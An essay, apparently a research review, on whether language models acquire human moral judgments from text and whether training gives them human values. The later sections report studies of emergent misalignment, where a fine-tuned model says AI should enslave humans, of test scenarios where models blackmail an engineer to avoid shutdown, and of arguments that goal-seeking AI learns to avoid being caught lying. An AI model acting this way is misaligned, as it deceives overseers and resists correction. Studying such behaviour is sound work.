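Visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from Delphi, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. It also reports that Delphi rated spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children as wasteful but $15 million as okay. Jiang and colleagues list other failures. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. It could also give wrong answers to questions almost anyone would get right, such as whether genocide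 is acceptable if it creates jobs.

The researchers also gave Delphi 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them overall, but roughly 6% of those about groups such as the poor and the homeless. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%. Prejudice may not explain all of that difference, because the first wording could be read as a factual claim, which would be false in some places.

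*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi on 16 acts that people find odd but not immoral. Delphi judged 11 of them "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. The preschoolers in Turiel's studies would probably have done better. However, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's data mixed moral judgments with other kinds, such as medical advice about soy allergies and a religious rule against coffee. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included breaches of convention because some psychologists doubt that anyone can separate them from moral offences. Delphi's errors may therefore come from the judgments it was trained on, and they don't show that ordinary text lacks the distinction between convention and morality.

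### Moral labels without a teacher

A cleaner test would use a base model and no textbook. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran such a test on four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. (The number before the "B" is roughly how many billions of adjustable numbers the model has.) They gave the models claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", each followed by "I think this claim is". Their method labels a few claims true or false at random. It then adds and changes labels one at a time to find a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. No human supplies the correct labels.

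With every model, the method's labels matched the human ones on at least 81% of 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank. The smaller Llama model did little better than guessing when the researchers asked it directly. The method also raised Mistral's score from 67% to 96% on the everyday moral cases in ETHICS, a set of short scenarios written by English-speaking crowdworkers. The method mislabeled about 4% of Delphi's human rights statements, compared with 12% when the base models answered directly.

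The method did worst on the questions that ETHICS classes as utilitarian, where Mistral reached 60%. These ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, for example playing hide-and-seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who gets tired enough to nap. The larger Llama model reached 82%, though we might expect such questions to be hard for a program without experiences.

These results are good evidence that base models pick up a lot about everyday morality. Swapping every "true" and "false" would make the labels no more contradictory, so avoiding contradictions cannot by itself have led the models to the human answers. They must have relied on what they had learned from text. The scores are probably inflated, though. ETHICS excluded scenarios on which its judges disagreed, so the hard cases were missing. Both collections had also been public for years, so the models may have been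 trained on some of the answers.

### What the models use to judge

A model could give the right verdicts without organising them in any way that resembles moral thought. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families: seven base models and their post-trained versions. They wrote scenarios for each of the five concerns of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, and calculated a direction for each concern inside each model. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

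In all seven base models, each of the five directions scored relevant posts higher than comparison texts more often than chance, though not always by much. The paper gives a general figure of more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others but did not create them. When the researchers pushed a model along a direction, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted to match in 68 of 70 cases, so the models use this information.

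Yu and colleagues go too far in concluding that language alone can produce a morality with several separate parts, as moral foundations theory holds, instead of one based only on harm. They started with five groups of scenarios. A model could tell stories about loyalty from stories about purity by topic, as it probably could with stories about kitchens and gardens, so it need not have divided morality into five by itself.

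Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the parts of a model that seem moral are specific to morality. They tested 14 small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 227 pairs of phrases. In one moral pair, the phrases were about comforting and mocking a crying child. In one pair about manners, a party guest either greeted or avoided the host. Other pairs concerned prudence, taste or the use of evidence, and some described good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct.

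The researchers focused on *attention heads*, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the verdict changed. They had already found ten heads in each model that stood out when it judged moral phrases. These heads contributed as much to verdicts about manners, prudence, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly as much when the prompt left out the word "morally" (0.90). Removing them weakened both moral and other verdicts by a fifth to a quarter.

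Researchers who search language models for moral concepts can mistake a response to a word for a response to moral content. Liga and colleagues had found patterns of activity that seemed to respond to moral content but were mostly detecting the word "morally". In one model, the patterns' average strength was 0.150 on moral prompts that ended in "morally" and 0.007 when the same prompts ended in "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts ended in "morally".

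Even so, the models could distinguish between kinds of norm. When prompted to say what a phrase was "a matter of", they chose the same standard as human judges 81% to 92% of the time. They can therefore make something like Turiel's distinction between morality and convention while using the same mechanism to judge both, which is closer to Sripada and Stich's idea of a general system for norms. This shows that a learner can draw the distinction without a separate mechanism for morality, though it doesn't show that children's minds work the same way.

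### Old books and their prejudices

If models get their moral information from text, different text should give them different morals. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. When researchers prompted one model with a phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a stock figure of hostile journalism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The wording of the prompt made such a continuation likely, and a larger model given a neutral opening produced a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on classical Chinese texts reproduces their views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

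Language models are in much the same position as the girl in the devout village. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next in a text, whether or not the text is right. A model trained on the elders' sermons would learn to condemn heretics as readily as a model trained on modern web pages learns to condemn slavery.

### The same model in another language

Most large models can answer in many languages, so researchers can compare one model's answers across languages, which is harder to do with people. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers in each language with those of people who had answered in that language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish,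 Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The models were trained mostly on English, so the answers that Hindi speakers rejected may reflect a weak grasp of Hindi. They do not show that Hindi carries less moral information than English. Qwen3.5-27B's reasons varied less across languages than its answers did. They appealed mainly to consequences in five languages and mainly to duty in Hindi. Farid and colleagues also traced OLMo-2-32B's answers back to its training text. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers came from matching passages, so it was not just copying judgments from that text.

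People usually think in the language of the question, but researchers can tell a model to read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested 13 models this way in English and Chinese. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma.

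*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) suggests that a language may carry traces of its speakers' experience. In ambiguous cases about a state that preys on its citizens, or betrayal within an organisation, models' answers in Danish and Japanese were much stricter than those in Hindi and Bengali. This difference fits international corruption ratings for the countries where people speak these languages. But weaker model performance in Hindi and Bengali could produce the same pattern.

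An audit of newer models, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), makes it harder to attribute such differences to the languages themselves. It put ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on behalf of people in ten countries. When the researchers switched from English to the local language, Claude's advice put more weight on family and community, Gemini's put more on the individual, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed. If the languages themselves caused the differences, all three models' advice should have shifted in the same direction.

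### Whose morality the models learned

In the same audit, all three models gave more individualist advice than people's answers to the World Values Survey would suggest. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at more than twice the average. Japan was the exception, with advice that was more traditional than the Japanese answers. Earlier models had a similar slant. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the values of five GPT models came closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Psychologists call such populations WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Telling a model which country to answer for brought it closer to local opinion in more than 70% of countries, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), but did not remove the slant.

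Training on mostly English text may not explain the models' Western slant. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the same slant in Qwen2.5 models, which a Chinese company trained on a great deal of Chinese, and found that a version of Llama adapted for Arabic did not move towards Arab values. The paper suggests that the test, which consists of ten survey questions in English, may be producing the slant. Post-training may also contribute, since a model will pick up Western preferences if most of the people who rate its answers are Western. The slant is well established for the usual tests, but nobody knows how much of it comes from the training text.

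### What this means for children

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models listed the considerations that matter in a moral case, and covered 83% to 89% of those that people had listed. The base models behind such systems started training without any moral principles, so text must contain enough information to predict a great many human moral judgments. According to the paper, many researchers thought until recently that a machine would need a built-in moral theory, or something like a human moral education, to understand morality.

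This weakens the claim that nobody could learn such judgments without inborn moral principles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about grammar, calling models an "existence proof" that a learner can pick up the rules from statistics. But nativists such as Mikhail mainly argued that *children* get too little evidence, and a model gets far more. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) says that people learn language despite a poverty of evidence, while models learn it "because of a richness of stimulus".

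Language models learn from far more language than children do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on the amount of language a child might encounter, set a limit of 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that they based this on estimates of all the speech around a child, including speech the child only overhears. Even a model in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) trained only on English published before 1930 read 260 billion tokens, around two thousand times as much.

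A model is also trained on web text that small children don't hear, including a great deal of law, sermons and advice columns, as well as philosophers' discussions of runaway trolleys. A model that judges Ned more harshly than Oscar may have learned the principle of double effect from an encyclopedia, whereas children seem to make the same distinction without reading about it.

Children have things that base models lack, including bodies that feel pain, other children who hit back, and parents who punish them. The models' success shows that a learner can predict many moral judgments without these things, but not that children learn morality without them. Moral development may also follow a different course in models than in children. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), nearly all the answers of 13 models used the language of Kohlberg's highest stages, which most people reach late or never.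 The study attributes this to post-training, so the result is weaker evidence about what models learn from text alone.

The results partly support the immersion view. McDowell called a language a store of wisdom about what is a reason for what, and language models show that a learner can get much of this wisdom from writing, without taking part in anyone's life. But the immersion view is about children who talk with other people and share their practices, and pretraining involves neither.

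Small models would be a fairer comparison. The classifiers trained on family conversations could barely recognise moral sentences, but they were very simple programs. *Mini Minds* (2023) trained two language models on child-sized amounts of text, and they generally beat comparable small models on parts of ETHICS. However, the researchers first gave them labelled moral examples, so these models were also taught moral judgments directly. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes a better design for studying grammar. It limits a model to as much language as a child hears, removes every direct example of a rule, and tests whether the model still learns it. Researchers could do the same for morality by removing every sentence that contrasts harm done on purpose with harm done as a side effect, then asking the model about Ned and Oscar.

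## Whether training on human language gives an AI system human values

A base model can predict that a man who robbed his grandmother will feel ashamed. That doesn't show that the model cares about grandmothers or would refuse to help rob one. A model with human values would have to act on them as well as describe them, even when it lost something by doing so.

### Concepts first, conduct later

In 2023 Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, made the strongest case that human language can supply most of what an AI system needs. He thinks much of the brain's cortex learns by predicting what comes next, as a language model does, while an older system learns from rewards such as food and warmth. Once a child is fed and warm, he argues, those rewards do little to guide what she does, and she falls back on her idea of what she ought to do. She learns that idea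 from people who constantly discuss who has behaved well or badly, and whose praise and scolding attach good and bad feelings to concepts like "fair".

On this account, human values are mainly concepts learned from culture, and only loosely tied to inborn drives. Millidge thinks this explains why people's values contradict one another, and why a conversation or a book can change them. The account also implies that a program trained on similar material should form similar concepts. The developer must then make the program act on those concepts, even under pressures such as a manipulative user or the program's own efforts to score well. If the program can redesign itself, its values must also persist when it reflects on them.

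Millidge warned that his essay went far beyond the science and was almost certainly wrong in many respects. He thought his account of how the brain forms values was right in outline but speculative, and he considered his point about reflection more speculative still. He was most confident that models would form the right concepts, and the evidence from base models largely supports this. He was least sure that training could reliably make them act on those concepts.

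Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Millidge's argument on the grounds that people value things they have trouble putting into words. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which he thinks language mostly shapes. Pietroski complained that McDowell stretched the word "language" in much the same way. The broader meaning weakens the argument because a child's concept of cruelty comes partly from being hit and seeing others cry, while a base model has only text.

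### Predicting a judgment and sharing it

A person can know what stealing is and not mind it, like the Artful Dodger in *Oliver Twist*. A base model seems at least as indifferent, since it can continue a swindler's letter as readily as a sermon. Millidge hoped that AI systems could learn from what people say about right and wrong instead of from what they do. But people also write about what they do, in court reports and war memoirs, and about villains they invent. Millidge acknowledged that a model that can portray a good character can also portray its opposite.

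Byrnes thinks that human morality depends on something text doesn't contain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets the goals and rewards for that learning. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he describes an inborn reward that he calls Approval Reward. When a person and her friend are paying attention to each other and the friend seems pleased, the person feels good. She also feels good when the friend is absent and she only imagines the friend's approval. That would explain why people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is looking. Byrnes argues that a robot whose owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever it followed the rules would instead learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules".

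Millidge and Byrnes disagree less about children than this suggests. Millidge accepts that people have an inborn drive for status, but thinks it leads them to pursue whatever their culture admires. They differ over whether concepts alone are enough for a system without such a drive. Byrnes grants that language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it, but says he does not know whether the resemblance will last as models become more powerful.

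His pessimism is mainly about systems that search for whatever actions will achieve a goal. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people), he argues that such a search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks language models avoid this because their abilities come almost entirely from imitating people. But developers now also train them by rewarding results, so the worry already applies to them to some degree. One possible answer is that a safe AI doesn't need human motives. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't have to build systems with long-term goals that we would be happy to see them pursue as hard as they can. That may be right about safety, but anyone who gives this answer is no longer claiming that the system has human values.

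### A narrow lesson in bad code

Teaching a model one bad habit can also make it act badly in unrelated areas, which suggests that its values are not separate habits. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% before. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread of bad habits *emergent misalignment*.

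Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither had this effect. The model therefore seems to have responded to what the code implied about someone who would provide it without a warning. Kovesi similarly thought that the same physical act could be a murder or something quite different, depending on why someone did it.

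*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the proposal that models learn to play many characters during pretraining and that post-training selects one, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on bad examples could then turn the assistant into a darker character, or make the model worse at keeping its characters apart. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found evidence that the darker character exists before this fine-tuning. He located a pattern of activity in a model that had not yet been given any bad examples. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broadly bad answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced bad answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf tested only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the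 pattern may not come from pretraining.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how badly a model behaves in the area it was trained on predicts how badly it will behave in another, and that nearly the same formula holds across different families of models. Good behavior can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty in realistic situations, and its behavior improved in areas where they had not trained it.

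These results support Millidge's idea that moral concepts form a connected web in models, as he thinks they do in people. They also show that a model can hold its values more loosely than a person usually does, since a builder who learns to skimp on cement may go on to cheat his customers in other ways but is unlikely to start recommending slavery.

### What models read about machines

Text about AI could teach a language model how it is expected to behave, much as hearing "boys don't cry" teaches a boy what people expect of him. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch on different text. They gave the models choices between two options, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. When the researchers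 filtered out most discussion of AI, the figure fell to 31%. When they instead added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, making up about 1% of the total text, it fell to 9%.

Documents about badly behaved AI raised the figure only to 51%, and had no effect on questions about situations that the documents did not cover. All the models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. If so, developers can't make a model good simply by keeping such examples out of its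 training data, and the same might be true of bringing up children.

The models were small, and picking one of two printed answers is very different from resisting temptation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closer to testing that. They trained base models on documents about an imaginary shipping business in which dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, even when that means hiring a more expensive crew. They then showed the models 8,192 examples of dispatchers' decisions. The charter and the desire for profit led to the same choice in every example, so the models could not learn from them which one mattered. When the two later conflicted, the main model followed the charter 90% of the time.

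The researchers repeated this with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favor profit. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and it chose the fair option less often when that option cost more. Yet its answers about the charter were as accurate as before, and it endorsed the charter about as often. In a related test, a model quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the profitable crew.

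Taylor's man who thinks revenge is base would reject it even if it were safe. The first model behaved as if it had a similar standard, since its choices hardly changed when fairness meant giving up more. The second could describe the standard and endorsed it in its answers, but followed it mainly when that meant giving up little. This shows that a developer can't find out whether a model holds a value by talking to it, though it doesn't show that the model is unlike us, since people do the same.

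### Rewards, reasons and customs

Developers can try to give a model values in several ways, each resembling one of the accounts of how children get theirs. Training by reward is closest to the view that values come from authority. A developer or another model scores the answers, and an automatic procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. But Hobbes's subjects obey the state because they fear punishment, while reward training changes the model's dispositions directly and need not make it afraid of anything. In that respect, it is more like the conditioning that Hanfling thought gives children their feelings about theft.

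Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also relies on written principles. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier "constitution" consisted mostly of explicit principles and guardrails. The current one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on judgment and includes the reasons for its guidance. Anthropic expects the explanations to make the document "more likely to cultivate good values during training", but admits that Claude may not always live up to those values.

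In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves better when its training examples include reasons. They used invented situations that tempt a model to do wrong, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did wrong 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its choice in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked even better, although in these the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave thoughtful advice.

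This is good evidence that examples of right conduct are not enough, but it is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. The researchers had told the model writing the better examples to value honesty, openness and deference to human decisions, so those examples contained more talk about values as well as more reasoning. A cleaner test would attach irrelevant or weak reasons to the same good choices.

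Developers who train a model on reasons adjust it until it produces those reasons. If this works with good reasons, it may also work with bad ones. The method looks rationalist, but a rationalist gives reasons so that other people can check them and reject bad ones. The model is more like Hanfling's child, who learns which answers count as good when she asks why she can't pull the cat's tail.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried something closer to immersion, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and the benefit survived later training by reward. Baines and colleagues saw a similar benefit vanish after further training, but some of their later examples contradicted the documents, whereas Anthropic's later training was meant to encourage good conduct. The contradictory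 examples may have undone the benefit, much as a child whose parents praise fairness but cheat their neighbours might also learn from the cheating.

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues have proposed a different aim, which they call *appropriateness*. On their theory, people mostly act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and communities maintain standards by approving and punishing. A good AI system would also learn the conventions of each setting. For example, an assistant that writes comedy would follow different conventions from one that answers customers' complaints. This aim therefore doesn't require everyone to agree on one set of values.

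This theory is close to the immersion view, and to Sripada and Stich's idea that people are born ready to pick up whatever norms surround them. But a child spends years among the same people, who remember what she did last week and may stop inviting her, whereas a model talks with millions of strangers and has no friendships at risk. The theory also has the immersion view's main difficulty, because an AI system that fitted in perfectly in the devout village would help to denounce heretics.

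### Which perspectives survive training

Whatever the method, people decide which answers count as good. Pretraining text is mostly English, a small group of people wrote Claude's constitution, and paid raters often supply the scores for reward-based training. If a small majority of raters prefers one kind of answer, the mathematics of that training can lead the model to give it almost every time.

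Suppose 55 out of every 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that the model starts out equally likely to give either. With the usual way of turning preferences into rewards, the best-scoring policy after training is

odds of A over B = (55/45)^β

where β is larger the further the developer lets the model move from its starting point. If β is 1, the model gives answer A 55% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 10, it gives A 88% of the time, and if β is 20, 98%. The 45 raters who preferred B have almost disappeared.

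Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied what happens to the side of a cultural divide that training does not favour. They used questions about everyday decisions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to put your own wishes or your family's first. For each of six such divides, they trained separate copies of three models towards each side. When trained on examples of the preferred answers, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, subjects the researchers had left out of the training.

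The training was meant to make the models favour one side, but it also made them worse at taking the other side when told to. A model trained towards individualism, for example, might still give the individualist answer when asked to decide as a collectivist would. This was usually because it could no longer tell which of the two answers was the collectivist one, and seldom because it refused. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models just to recognise each side's answer, the models regained much of the lost ability and mostly kept their own leaning.

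Bernard Williams's anthropologist could learn how a community used "chaste" without changing her own views. These models, by contrast, lost their understanding of a view as they were trained out of holding it. Most commercial models get more varied training, so the loss may be smaller for them. But an assistant has to understand values it doesn't share to help people who hold them, or to follow local conventions as Leibo and colleagues recommend.

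### When models write what people read

Models already learn some of their morality from other models. Tice and colleagues had several models write nearly 15 million documents about how AI behaves. Claude wrote and revised many of the examples that Kutasov and colleagues used to train Claude. Claude's constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

People also read what models write, and may learn from it. Millidge expected AI systems to eventually take part in the process by which human values change, and probably to dominate it, but he did not discuss the consequences. One likely consequence is that people will mistake a single model's view for wide agreement, which people in Ayars and Nichols's research took as evidence that a moral claim was true for everyone. A girl who reads the same view in a hundred articles will reasonably think it widely held, even if one model wrote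 them all and she has heard from only one source, like the girl in the devout village.

AI systems trained on human language could also affect how moral words change. In Kovesi's example, bus conductors coined "misticket" for tickets that kept getting them into trouble. A model could spread such a word quickly, but it has never faced the kind of trouble that led the conductors to coin it. If models produced most writing and favoured the majority's phrasing, people with an unusual grievance might find it harder to get others to use their word for it.

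The effect could also be the opposite. Douglass had to piece together what "abolition" meant from a dictionary and a newspaper. A model that still understood unpopular views could have explained the word to him in a minute and given him the best arguments on both sides.
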